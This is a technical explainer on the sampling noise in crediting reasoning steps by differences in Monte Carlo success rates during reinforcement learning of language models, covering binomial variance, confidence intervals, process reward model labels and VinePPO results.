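# Estimation noise when reasoning steps are credited by differences in Monte Carlo success rates

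## How is a reasoning step credited by a change in success rate?

Large language models solve mathematical problems by writing out a chain of reasoning and then an answer. Developers often train them on such problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The score is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution far more easily than it can check the reasoning. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing that score among the steps. One family of methods credits each step with the amount by which it changed the model's probability of finishing correctly. To estimate that probability, the model finishes the solution several times from the same point and a program counts the correct answers.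 With few completions, the random error in these estimates can be larger than the change the step caused.

### Why the final answer is not enough

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The model writes several solutions to one problem, and every step in a solution gets the same training signal, which is the solution's score minus the group's average. If half of the solutions are correct, every step of a correct solution gets +0.5, whether it is the decisive substitution or a restatement of the question. Every step of a failed solution gets −0.5, including the sound steps before the mistake.

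A failed solution can contain many correct steps before its first mistake. Yang and colleagues used a second model to locate the first mistake in failed solutions to hard problems, and more than 60 per cent of the mistakes came after the fiftieth step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives solution lengths of about 500 tokens (word fragments) for a grade-school problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Giving every step in a solution the same credit does sort good steps from bad over a very large number of attempts, because good steps turn up more often in solutions that succeed, but it is impossible to tell from one solution which step earned the reward.

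### Definitions and procedure

A step is a unit of reasoning that receives one credit, such as a line, a sentence or a fixed-length segment. The prefix after step t is the problem plus the first t steps. A completion, or rollout, is one sampled continuation from a prefix to a final answer, and it scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The policy is the language model that the steps or completions are sampled from.

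The success rate V_t is the probability that a completion sampled from the prefix after step t is correct. V_0 is therefore the chance of solving the problem from its statement alone. In a solution of n steps, V_n is simply 1 or 0, because the answer is already on the page. The step credit, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the advantage, is the difference between neighbouring success rates:

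credit of step t = V_t − V_(t−1)

These rates can't be observed directly, so they have to be estimated. The first task is to split the finished solution into steps. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of credit into the reinforcement learning of language models with *VinePPO*. They split grade-school solutions at line breaks. For competition problems, they also split at full stops and commas, kept formulas whole where they could, and tried to split any piece longer than 100 characters again, for example at an equals sign.

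From each prefix the policy then writes K completions. A program checks the final answers, and the fraction that are correct is the Monte Carlo estimate of the success rate:

V̂_t = (number of correct completions) / K

The estimated credit for a step is V̂_t − V̂_(t−1), and every token in the step receives it. Kazemnejad and colleagues set K to 9 by default.

In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the problem is to find a/b when (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is pure imaginary. The estimated success rate is 0.4 at the start and still 0.4 after step 1, which is only a statement that the left-hand side can be expanded. Step 2 carries out the multiplication, and the rate rises to 1.0 and stays there for the remaining three steps. Step 2 is therefore credited with +0.6 and the other four steps with 0. On a subset of competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps changed the estimated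 success rate little or not at all, for both models they examined.

A step's credit is V_t − V_(t−1) rather than V_t alone, because V_t includes what earlier steps had already achieved. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which ranking steps by V_t keeps one that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20, only because the harmful step started from a better prefix.

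When the same policy generates both the steps and the completions, V_(t−1) equals the average of V_t over all possible next steps, weighted by their probability under the policy. A positive credit therefore means that the step is better than the policy's average next step, and the credits of all possible next steps, weighted the same way, average to 0.

### A five-step example

In this invented example, the true success rate is known after each step of a correct five-step solution. Two steps leave it unchanged, and one accounts for most of the increase.

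| Point in the solution | True success rate | Credit of the step just written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before step 1 | 0.50 | |
| After step 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| After step 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After step 4 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| After step 5 | 1 | +0.10 |

The credits add up to 0.50, because each intermediate success rate is added once and subtracted once, which leaves V_5 − V_0 = 1 − 0.50. Rewarding only the final answer and subtracting the group's average, also 0.50, would have given each of the five steps +0.50, including the idle ones.

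A failed attempt at the same problem has credits that add up to 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, but some of them can be positive. If its success rates were 0.50, 0.60, 0.10 and 0, the credits for its three steps would be +0.10, −0.50 and −0.10, with the largest drop at the second step, where the solution went wrong.

### Restarting from a prefix

The procedure requires restarting from the middle of a solution. Most reinforcement learning environments do not allow this, and standard software for such experiments can only reset to the initial state. A language model can restart mid-solution because it produces each token from the preceding text, so one can feed the partial solution back in as a prompt and continue sampling.

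The restored state is very close to the original but not identical. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on how it groups requests, so a re-fed prefix yields slightly different token probabilities from the original run. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how this affects the credits of single tokens, each compared with the runner-up token at the same position. One pass of completions started from the stored internal state, a second repeated the first exactly, and a third started from re-fed text. In the main configuration, the sign of the credit (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass for 33.8 per cent of tokens with re-fed text, compared with 15.1 per cent in the exact repeat.

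Most of these changes were moves to or from zero, and the average shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Re-feeding the text therefore seems to add some noise without biasing the credits. All three passes were identical when the processor routines added numbers in a fixed order. Matteson tested small models on grade-school problems, and only at tokens where the model had come close to choosing differently, so the rates may not carry over to the credits of whole steps. Models that browse the web or edit files face a larger obstacle because, as Zhang points out, re-feeding the text does not restore the outside environment.

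### What the credits are for

In reinforcement learning, the credit scales the update to the step's tokens. A positive credit raises the probability that the policy generates them again, and a negative credit lowers it. The completions affect the update only through the estimated success rates.

The second use is training data for process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. People can label steps by hand, but this is expensive. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) lists Math-Shepherd, MiPS and OmegaPRM among the studies that introduced Monte Carlo labels instead. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) generated six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 problems and sampled eight completions from every step. Their "hard"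 label counts a step as correct if any of the eight completions reaches the right answer, and their "soft" label is the fraction that do.

Both labels record the level V̂_t rather than its change from one step to the next. Setlur and colleagues trained their scoring models, which they call process advantage verifiers, to predict that change.

### Errors that more completions do not remove

An estimated credit can mislead even when K is very large, because the completions may measure something other than what the user of the credit intends. Zhang argues that credit has a definite meaning only relative to a stated policy for the completions and a stated way of checking the result. If the completing model is so strong that it succeeds from any point, every step gets a credit near 0. Setlur and colleagues point out that the same happens when the model is so weak that it almost never succeeds.

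Between those extremes, the ranking of steps can change. Suppose a different completer tries four times from each prefix of the five-step example and submits a correct answer if any attempt finds one. Its success rate is 1 − (1 − V_t)^4, so step 2 gets a credit of 0.9744 − 0.9375 = +0.0369 and step 4 gets 0.9999 − 0.9744 = +0.0255. Step 4 now gets less credit than step 2, although it got three times as much under the original policy.

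Whether this counts as an error depends on the use. In reinforcement learning with the policy's own completions, the policy's own chance of success is the right quantity to estimate. But the same number can be wrong as a measure of whether a step is mathematically correct. *GenPRM* (2025) notes that on hard problems the completing model may rarely find the answer even from a correct step, so the step gets a bad label. *SCAN* (2025) notes more generally that a scorer trained on such labels learns the completing model's potential to reach the answer.

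A comparison by Zhang and colleagues fits this account. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with completions and once with a large model that judged each step, then trained a scorer on each set of labels. They tested both scorers on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or pass the solution as sound. On olympiad problems, the scorer trained on completions passed only 41 per cent of the sound solutions, while the scorer trained on the large model's judgements passed 97 per cent. On grade-school problems, where completers seldom fail, the scorer trained on completions had the better overall score. Some of the gap on hard problems probably comes from having only eight completions per step, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the completer's weakness.

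The other lasting error comes from the answer check, which accepts a wrong argument if it reaches the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, illustrate one type with the fraction 16/64, where striking out the two sixes leaves 1/4, which happens to be correct. The step that strikes out the sixes would have a success rate close to 1 however many completions one sampled.

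In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check correct-answer solutions from three other models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 per cent of them. This figure is approximate because it relies on an automated judge. Memory may be part of the explanation. When Mang and colleagues made a model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33 to 73 per cent of the problems, depending on the benchmark. A model that already ranks the correct answer among its likely candidates can sometimes reach it from a flawed prefix, so the flawed step keeps its credit.

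### Sampling noise

Sampling noise is a separate source of error, present even when the completer is the right one and every correct answer rests on a valid argument. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the true success rate as a hidden quantity and the number of successes as one observation of it, which could differ if the same model sampled again. In the five-step example, step 3 leaves the success rate at 0.60 and so should get no credit. But with K = 4, three of the four completions sampled before the step might be correct and only two of the four sampled after it, giving an estimated credit of 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. By the binomial formula, this pair of counts occurs about 12 per cent of the time, and the reverse pair, which would give the step +0.25, is equally likely. With more completions, both fractions approach 0.60 and the spurious credit shrinks towards zero.

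## How noisy is a success rate from a few completions, and why is a difference of two noisier?

A step that doesn't change the true success rate can easily receive a credit of −0.25 when four completions are sampled before it and four after it. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials with the same chance of success, determines how often such errors occur and how large they usually are. For each prefix, the calculation depends only on the true success rate V and the number of completions K.

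### The variance of one success rate

The score of a single completion is 1 with probability V and 0 with probability 1 − V, so its mean is V. Squaring the score changes nothing, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, and the mean of the squared score is therefore also V. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

variance of one score = V − V² = V(1 − V)

Variances of independent quantities add, so the total of K scores has variance K·V(1 − V). Dividing the total by K, to turn a count into a fraction, divides the variance by K²:

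variance of V̂ = V(1 − V) / K

The standard error, the square root of this variance, is the typical size of the random error in V̂. When K is large, about two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true rate and about 95 per cent within two.

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for completions of mathematical solutions and proves that no other unbiased estimate from the same K scores has a smaller variance. *GraphPO* (2026), a training method that samples solutions as a branching structure, uses the formula for the score of each branch. The derivation requires the completions to be independent and to share one success rate, as they do when the same model writes each one separately from the same prefix with the same sampling settings.

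Some papers use "noise" in a different sense. *SCAN* applies the word mainly to errors caused by an imperfect completing model, which extra completions do not remove. Sun and colleagues compare the estimate with the completing model's own success rate, so they attribute the error in Monte Carlo labels mainly to variance rather than bias. The variance formula measures only the error relative to that success rate.

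| Completions K | Standard error at V = 0.5 | Standard error at V = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

Published work mostly falls in the upper rows. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions, Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine, and the training data in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* has sixteen per prefix. With eight completions and a true rate of 0.60, as after step 2 of the five-step example, the only possible estimates within 0.1 of the true rate are 0.50 and 0.625. These occur 51 per cent of the time, so almost half of estimates are off by more than 0.1.

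### Where the noise peaks and how fast it falls

The numerator V(1 − V) equals 0.25 − (V − 0.5)², so it is largest at V = 0.5 and falls to 0 at V = 0 and V = 1. If a prefix always leads to a correct answer, every completion scores 1, so the scores don't vary. Each completion's score is least predictable when the prefix leads to a correct answer half of the time.

The standard error changes little with V near its maximum. At V = 0.3 or V = 0.7 it is only 8 per cent below the maximum, and at V = 0.9 it is still 60 per cent of the maximum. Most prefixes of a problem that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails therefore have a standard error close to the maximum.

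On very hard problems the absolute error is small, but it can still exceed the success rate being estimated. At V = 0.05 and K = 8, the standard error is 0.077. About 66 per cent of the time, all eight completions fail and the estimate is 0, the same estimate that a prefix with no chance of success would get.

The standard error is proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many completions. In the table, at V = 0.5, cutting the standard error from 0.25 to 0.125 takes 12 more completions, from 4 to 16. Halving it again takes 48 more, and a third halving, to 0.031, takes another 192.

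### Bounds on a single success rate

The standard error depends on V, which is unknown. One way round this is a bound that holds whatever V is. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Gate*, use Hoeffding's inequality for this purpose in a system that scores the reasoning steps of a model answering questions about videos. With probability at least 1 − η,

|V̂ − V| ≤ √( ln(2/η) / (2K) )

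where ln is the natural logarithm and η is the accepted chance of failure. For η = 0.05 and K = 8 the right-hand side is √(3.69/16) = 0.48. An estimate of 0.5 from eight completions would then only place the true rate somewhere between 0.02 and 0.98.

The usual binomial approximation for a 95 per cent margin is 1.96 standard errors, which at K = 8 gives 0.35 if V = 0.5 and 0.21 if V = 0.9. Hoeffding's bound is wider because it holds for every possible V and for any score between 0 and 1, including partial marks. At V = 0.5, an error above 0.48 occurs only if all eight completions succeed or all eight fail. This happens 0.8 per cent of the time, well under the 5 per cent that the bound allows. Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√K.

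Researchers usually estimate the standard error by substituting V̂ for the true rate, which gives the plug-in standard error √(V̂(1 − V̂)/K). This fails badly when all K completions agree. Eight successes out of eight give V̂ = 1 and a standard error of exactly 0, even though the true rate is still uncertain. At a true rate of 0.9, all completions succeed 43 per cent of the time when K = 8 and 66 per cent of the time when K = 4.

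The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids the problem by computing the standard error at each candidate value of V instead of at V̂. It keeps every V that satisfies

|V̂ − V| ≤ 1.96 · √( V(1 − V) / K )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in V whose two roots are the ends of the interval. If all K completions succeed, V̂ is 1 and the inequality reduces to V ≥ K/(K + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96². For K = 8 the interval runs from 0.68 to 1. A prefix with a true rate of 0.68 would produce eight successes out of eight between 4 and 5 per cent of the time, so we can't rule out that rate with much confidence after seeing eight successes. By symmetry, eight failures give an interval from 0 to 0.32.

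| Correct out of 8 | Plug-in 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.45 to 1.05 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.65 to 1.10 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 to 1 | 0.68 to 1 |

The plug-in interval also extends above 1 for six or seven successes. Both the plug-in and Wilson intervals are meant to contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 0.9, the plug-in interval contains it after five, six or seven successes but not after eight, which amounts to only 56 per cent of cases. The Wilson interval contains it after six, seven or eight successes, or 96 per cent of cases.

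In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the plug-in and Wilson intervals over the whole range of V. They studied a model's accuracy on a small benchmark, but the statistics are the same, with questions in place of completions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. The plug-in interval contained the true rate less often than its stated level. Even with 100 trials, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to the stated level, including at small sizes.

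So did a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely before any data are collected. For eight successes out of eight, it runs from 0.66 to 0.997, very close to Wilson's. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods define an interval differently. Either is reasonable for a success rate from a few completions, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend both.

### The variance of a difference

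A step credit subtracts one estimate from another. If separate completions produced the two estimates, their errors are independent. Subtraction doesn't cancel independent errors, because an estimate that happens to be too high before the step says nothing about whether the estimate after it will also be too high. The variances add:

variance of (V̂_t − V̂_(t−1)) = [ V_t(1 − V_t) + V_(t−1)(1 − V_(t−1)) ] / K

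When the step leaves the success rate unchanged, the two terms are equal, so the variance of the difference is twice that of one estimate. The standard error is then √2, or about 1.41, times as large. At V = 0.5 and K = 8, it rises from 0.177 to 0.25, the same as for a single success rate from four completions. If the two estimates shared completions, the formula would need another term for the correlation between their errors.

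Hoeffding's bound widens by the same factor. At K = 8 and 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed margin is √(3.69/8) = 0.68 for a credit, compared with 0.48 for one success rate. A credit whose true value is zero could be estimated anywhere between −0.68 and 0.68 and still be within the bound.

The formula gives the following values for the five-step example with eight completions per prefix. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the true credit divided by the standard error of its estimate.

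| Step | Success rate before and after | True credit | Standard error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.90, 1 | +0.10 | 0.11 | 0.9 |

The true credit is larger than its standard error only at step 4. Steps 2 and 5 have the same true credit, but the noise at step 5 is less than half as large. Step 5 is less noisy because the success rate before it is already 0.90, where a single estimate varies less, and because the final success rate is exactly 1 and needs no sampling.

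Under the binomial distribution with K = 8, the estimated credit for step 2 is negative 25 per cent of the time and zero another 18 per cent, even though the step raises the chance of success by 0.10. The estimate for step 4 is negative 4 per cent of the time and zero 8 per cent. The estimate for step 5 is never negative, because every completion after that step succeeds and the estimate of the earlier rate cannot exceed 1. But it is zero whenever all eight completions from the preceding prefix succeed, which happens 43 per cent of the time.

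With eight completions on each side, the estimated credit can also only be a multiple of 0.125, so it can never equal the true credit of 0.10. The closest possible estimate is 0.125.

Each success rate estimated partway through a solution also affects two credits, with opposite signs. If the estimate after step 2 is 0.15 too high, that error raises step 2's credit by 0.15 and lowers step 3's by the same amount. The variance formula still holds for each individual credit, but a step that has no effect will tend to look harmful if it follows an overestimate.

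### Why the signal shrinks as well

A step's credit is harder to estimate than a success rate mainly because it is smaller, and less because its standard error is √2 times larger. After step 2, the true success rate is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.17. The rate is about 3.5 times its standard error, so eight completions give a rough idea of it. The credit of step 2 is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.25, a ratio of 0.4. This ratio is lower by a factor of nearly nine because the credit is 6 times smaller than the success rate and its standard error is about 1.4 times larger.

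Credits are generally small in long solutions, because the credits in one solution add up to V_n − V_0, which can't exceed 1. If a correct solution has fifty steps, starts at V_0 = 0.50, and has a success rate that never falls, its credits add up to 0.50 and average 0.01 per step.

Success rates can also fall and recover, which allows the individual credits to be larger than their total suggests. There is still a limit on their average size when the policy completes its own solutions. At any prefix the credits of the possible next steps average to zero, so a large credit at one step does not predict the sign of the credits that follow it. Credits at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of their total, V_n − V_0. The final rate V_n is 1 with probability V_0 and 0 otherwise, which gives

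average over solutions of (sum of squared credits) = V_0(1 − V_0)

When V_0 = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25 no matter how many steps the solution is divided into, so the average squared credit over n steps is 0.25/n. The square root of this average, a measure of the typical size of a credit, is 0.22 for five steps and 0.07 for fifty.

Sampling noise does not depend on n in this way. With success rates near 0.5 and eight completions from each of the two prefixes, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25, whether the solution has five steps or fifty. Splitting a solution into more steps can give more detailed credit, but it divides the same total change in success rate among more estimates.

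### A step with no effect

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps change the success rate little or not at all, so it is useful to calculate exactly how noisy the estimated credit is when the true credit is zero. Suppose the success rate is 0.5 both before and after a step, and the model writes eight completions from each prefix.

At a success rate of 0.5, failures are as likely as successes, so we can count successes after the step and failures before it without changing the probabilities. The two estimates, each from 8 completions, are equal exactly when these counts add up to 8. This has the same probability as getting 8 heads in 16 tosses of a fair coin, which is 12,870/65,536, or 19.6 per cent. Other totals give the probabilities of the other differences.

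| Size of the estimated credit, either sign | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.6% |
| 0.125 | 34.9% |
| 0.25 | 24.4% |
| 0.375 | 13.3% |
| 0.5 or more | 7.7% |

The estimated credit is zero, the correct value, only about one time in five. It is wrong by at least 0.25 about 45 per cent of the time, and positive and negative errors are equally likely. If both success rates were 0.9, the two estimates would agree 35 per cent of the time and differ by at least 0.25 19 per cent of the time. If both rates were exactly 0, or both exactly 1, the estimates would always agree.

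A large estimated credit is therefore weak evidence that a step had any effect. An idle step at V = 0.5 gets an estimated credit of +0.25 or more 23 per cent of the time, and a step that truly raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.6 gets one 37 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of steps were idle and the rest were useful steps of this kind, 71 per cent of the steps with an estimated credit of at least +0.25 would still be idle.

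Noise alone can also exceed a threshold that looks modest. *ATLaS* (2025), a method for training language-model agents on the steps that matter most, marks a step as critical if an estimated difference in value exceeds 0.1. If a rule accepted any rise above 0.1, with K = 8 and correct-or-incorrect scoring, one more success after the step than before it would be enough, because each success adds 0.125 to the estimate. A step that left the true success rate unchanged at V = 0.5 would pass 40 per cent of the time.

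An estimated credit of zero is weak evidence that a step had no effect. If all eight completions succeed both before and after a step, the credit is 0 and its plug-in standard error is also 0, which makes the estimate look exact. Bowyer and colleagues found that plug-in intervals for differences between two small samples contain the true difference far less often than their stated confidence level implies. They suggest Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates, as a better alternative. Here it runs from −0.32 to +0.32, a range that includes the effect of a step that lowered the success rate from 1 to 0.8.

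*ForkGRPO* (2026) measures how stable these differences are. Its method trains diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions over several passes. The test took intermediate states from grade-school problems and compared samples of 2, 4, 8 and 16 completions per state with a reference of 32, over 20 repetitions. The sign of the difference between neighbouring states matched the reference in 74.4 per cent of cases with 2 completions, 84.1 with 4, 92.3 with 8 and 94.8 with 16.

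The 92.3 per cent agreement at K = 8 is far higher than the binomial calculations for small credits suggest, but it is measured against a noisy reference. At V = 0.5, a difference between two rates from 32 completions each has a standard error of 0.125. For an idle step, whose true credit is zero, the two rates would differ about 90 per cent of the time, and the reference would wrongly record a positive or negative credit. The smaller samples also appear to come from the same 32 completions. If so, they share some of the reference's errors, and agreement with the reference overstates agreement with the truth.

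The reported errors in the success rates are harder to explain. The average error falls from 0.22 with 4 completions to 0.07 with 8, but under independent sampling it should fall only to about 0.14, even after allowing for the overlap with the reference. Something other than the sample size may have changed between the two measurements, or the scores may not be independent successes and failures. The figures do support the idea that more completions make the signs more stable, but they are weak evidence that eight are enough.

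## When does the noise average out, and when does it become a systematic error?

With eight completions per prefix, the estimated credit of a single step is often mostly noise. Training on such credits can still work if the procedure multiplies each update by the raw difference V̂_t − V̂_(t−1), because positive and negative errors then cancel over many solutions. The errors may not cancel if the procedure takes absolute values, picks the largest credit, applies a threshold or divides by an estimated spread.

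### Why noise in the raw difference does not redirect learning

Policy gradient methods estimate how to change the model's parameters so that its average score rises. Each step contributes

g_t · (V_t − V_(t−1))

where g_t is the direction in which the parameters must move to make step t more likely. Using estimated success rates adds a second term, g_t times the estimation error. The completions are fresh samples, so for any given solution the error averages to zero over repeated sampling, and the added term averages to zero with it. This is why Kazemnejad and colleagues can state that the gradient is unbiased for any K ≥ 1.

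Step 2 of the five-step example raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.60, so its true credit is +0.10. With one completion sampled before the step and one after it, the estimated credit is +1 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, −1 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and 0 otherwise. None of these values equals the true credit, but over many repetitions the estimates average 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10.

Noise increases the number of solutions that training needs. If steps like this one appear in many solutions, their average credit exceeds twice its standard error after about 25 occurrences with K = 8 and about 196 with K = 1. The result also applies only to the gradient at the current parameters, so with a high learning rate, one noisy update can make the model worse before later updates correct it.

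Real training systems adjust the raw differences before using them. Kazemnejad and colleagues rescale the credits in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a large batch, this changes the size of the update much more than its direction. But noise inflates the standard deviation, so rescaling shrinks the contribution of the true credits. If true credits have a typical size of 0.07 and the noise has a standard error of 0.25, a credit of +0.10 becomes about 0.4 after rescaling, instead of the 1.4 it would be without noise. Their algorithm also limits how far an update can move a token's probability, and the limit depends on the sign of the credit. The unbiased result therefore holds exactly for the raw gradient but only approximately for the whole algorithm.

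### Outcome reward has the same expected gradient

Step credits from the policy's own completions do not change the expected gradient either, compared with giving every step the final score R. Among all solutions that share the first t steps, R averages V_t, so the expected contribution of step t under final scores is the average of g_t · V_t. Subtracting the success rate V_(t−1) does not change this average, because V_(t−1) is fixed before the policy chooses step t and g_t averages to zero over the policy's possible next steps. It averages to zero because the probabilities of those steps add up to 1.

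Setlur and colleagues make this argument for a training objective that adds step credits to the outcome reward. They conclude that if the credits come from the policy being trained, the update is the same as with outcome reward alone. Strictly, the combined gradient is (1 + α) times the outcome gradient, where α is the weight on the step credits, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

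Any benefit from the policy's own step credits must then come from lower variance or from non-linear parts of the algorithm, such as rescaling. Setlur and colleagues instead sample completions from a different policy, which changes the expected gradient. They report that reinforcement learning with scoring models trained on the resulting credits needed about one sixth as many samples as with outcome reward.

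Using a different model as the completer can also misdirect training. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested their own version of this method on a path-finding task that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. The completions came from stronger models with about 65 and 85 per cent accuracy on the task. About half of the steps, or slightly more, then received non-zero credit, but the trained model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the completers were too unlike the model being trained. The result comes from one small model and one artificial task.

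### How much variance the difference removes

Take a step that leaves the success rate at V. One way to credit it is R − V̂_(t−1), the final score minus a baseline from K completions. R is a single score with variance V(1 − V), and the baseline adds V(1 − V)/K:

variance of outcome minus baseline = V(1 − V)(1 + 1/K)

The difference between two estimates has a variance of 2V(1 − V)/K, so the variance of the outcome version is (K + 1)/2 times as large. The two variances are equal at K = 1, where the difference just replaces the solution's own score with the score of one new completion. At K = 9, the outcome version has five times the variance. These formulas hold approximately when a step changes the success rate only slightly.

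| Completions K | Standard error, outcome minus baseline | Standard error, difference | Ratio of variances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 5 |

These values are for V = 0.5. As K grows, the standard error of the outcome version cannot fall below 0.50, because one solution has only one final score. Zhang's survey writes the credit in VinePPO as outcome minus baseline, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues define it as the difference in Monte Carlo success rates. Both have the same expected gradient, but at K = 9 their noise differs greatly.

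Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common outcome-based method, uses the group's average score as the baseline for every step and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, and if the average equals V_0, a step that leaves the success rate unchanged at V receives a credit with a mean square of V(1 − V) + (V − V_0)². Success rates after any given number of steps average to V_0 over many solutions, so this expression averages to V_0(1 − V_0), or 0.25 when V_0 = 0.5.

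The noise in a difference falls as the answer becomes settled. Suppose late in the solution V is 0.95 for half of the attempts and 0.05 for the rest. The difference then has a variance of 0.095 even at K = 1. A single completion per prefix can therefore improve on GRPO, although it has no advantage over an outcome score with a baseline from the same prefix.

### What VinePPO achieved

VinePPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that normally trains a second model, the critic, to predict success rates. VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo estimates and leaves the other settings unchanged. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested it on two models trained on mathematical text, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, using high-school competition problems (MATH) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K). Every reinforcement learning method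 trained on 64 solutions per problem. The table gives accuracy on test problems, with K = 9.

| Model and problems | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

With RhoMath on MATH, accuracy rose from 19.9 per cent with one completion (K = 1) to 21.2 with three and 23.0 with nine, against 18.1 for PPO. Since the raw expected gradient is the same for every K, the rise is good evidence that noise lowers accuracy when the number of training solutions is fixed. But the test set has only 500 problems, so going from one completion to three added just six or seven correct answers, and the MATH comparison covers only the smaller model.

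To check the accuracy of the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 completions from each prefix and treated the resulting success rates as the true values. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the average absolute error was 0.03 for VinePPO and 0.11 for the critic. The critic's errors were systematic, since it often gave high values to prefixes with low success rates, and vice versa. Its error grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank.

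Another test compared five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix, to see whether each method could identify the one with the highest success rate. The critic's accuracy was close to chance (20 per cent) for most of training, while VinePPO usually picked the right step. The critic had looked well trained by a standard measure, because it explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in success rates. A critic can explain that much variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, but ranking next steps depends on much smaller differences within one solution.

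An average error of 0.03 is possible with nine completions if most prefixes have a success rate V at or near 0 or 1. The binomial formula gives an average absolute error of 0.137 at V = 0.5, 0.018 at V = 0.99, and zero at V = 0 or 1. The average would be 0.03, for example, if 78 per cent of prefixes had a success rate of 0 or 1 and the other 22 per cent had a success rate of 0.5.

Between 70 and 90 per cent of VinePPO's estimates also fell within 0.05 of the reference value. No estimate could be that close if the true rate were 0.5, because the nearest fractions with nine completions, 4/9 and 5/9, are each 0.056 away. Most prefixes must therefore have had success rates close to 0 or 1. The low average error is a poor guide to prefixes with success rates near 0.5, where a step credit still has a standard error of about 0.24.

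VinePPO's extra completions lengthened the average training step on MATH from 80 to 380 seconds for RhoMath and from 312 to 583 seconds for DeepSeekMath. It still reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster for RhoMath and 1.51 times faster for DeepSeekMath, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer steps. The DeepSeekMath figures are consistent with each other. For RhoMath, however, taking 9 times fewer steps that are each 4.75 times as long would make training only 1.9 times faster, so the average step times can't fully explain the reported factor of 3.0.

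### Later tests and longer reasoning

Kazemnejad and colleagues capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, which is very short by 2026 standards. Prakash and Buvanesh reproduced part of their result on an easier version of the path-finding task, where the model began with a success rate of about 20 per cent. VinePPO needed fewer training iterations than a variant of GRPO, but each iteration took about five times as long. On the hard version, no completion succeeded, so every estimated success rate and every credit was zero. The estimates were unbiased, but they gave the model nothing to learn from, and sampling more completions per prefix didn't help.

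*ProAct* (2026) reports that in the puzzle game 2048, value estimates from ten simulated games per position led to worse play than immediate per-move rewards alone, and attributes this to the estimates' high variance. However, the simulations used random moves, so they did not estimate the trained policy's own success rate.

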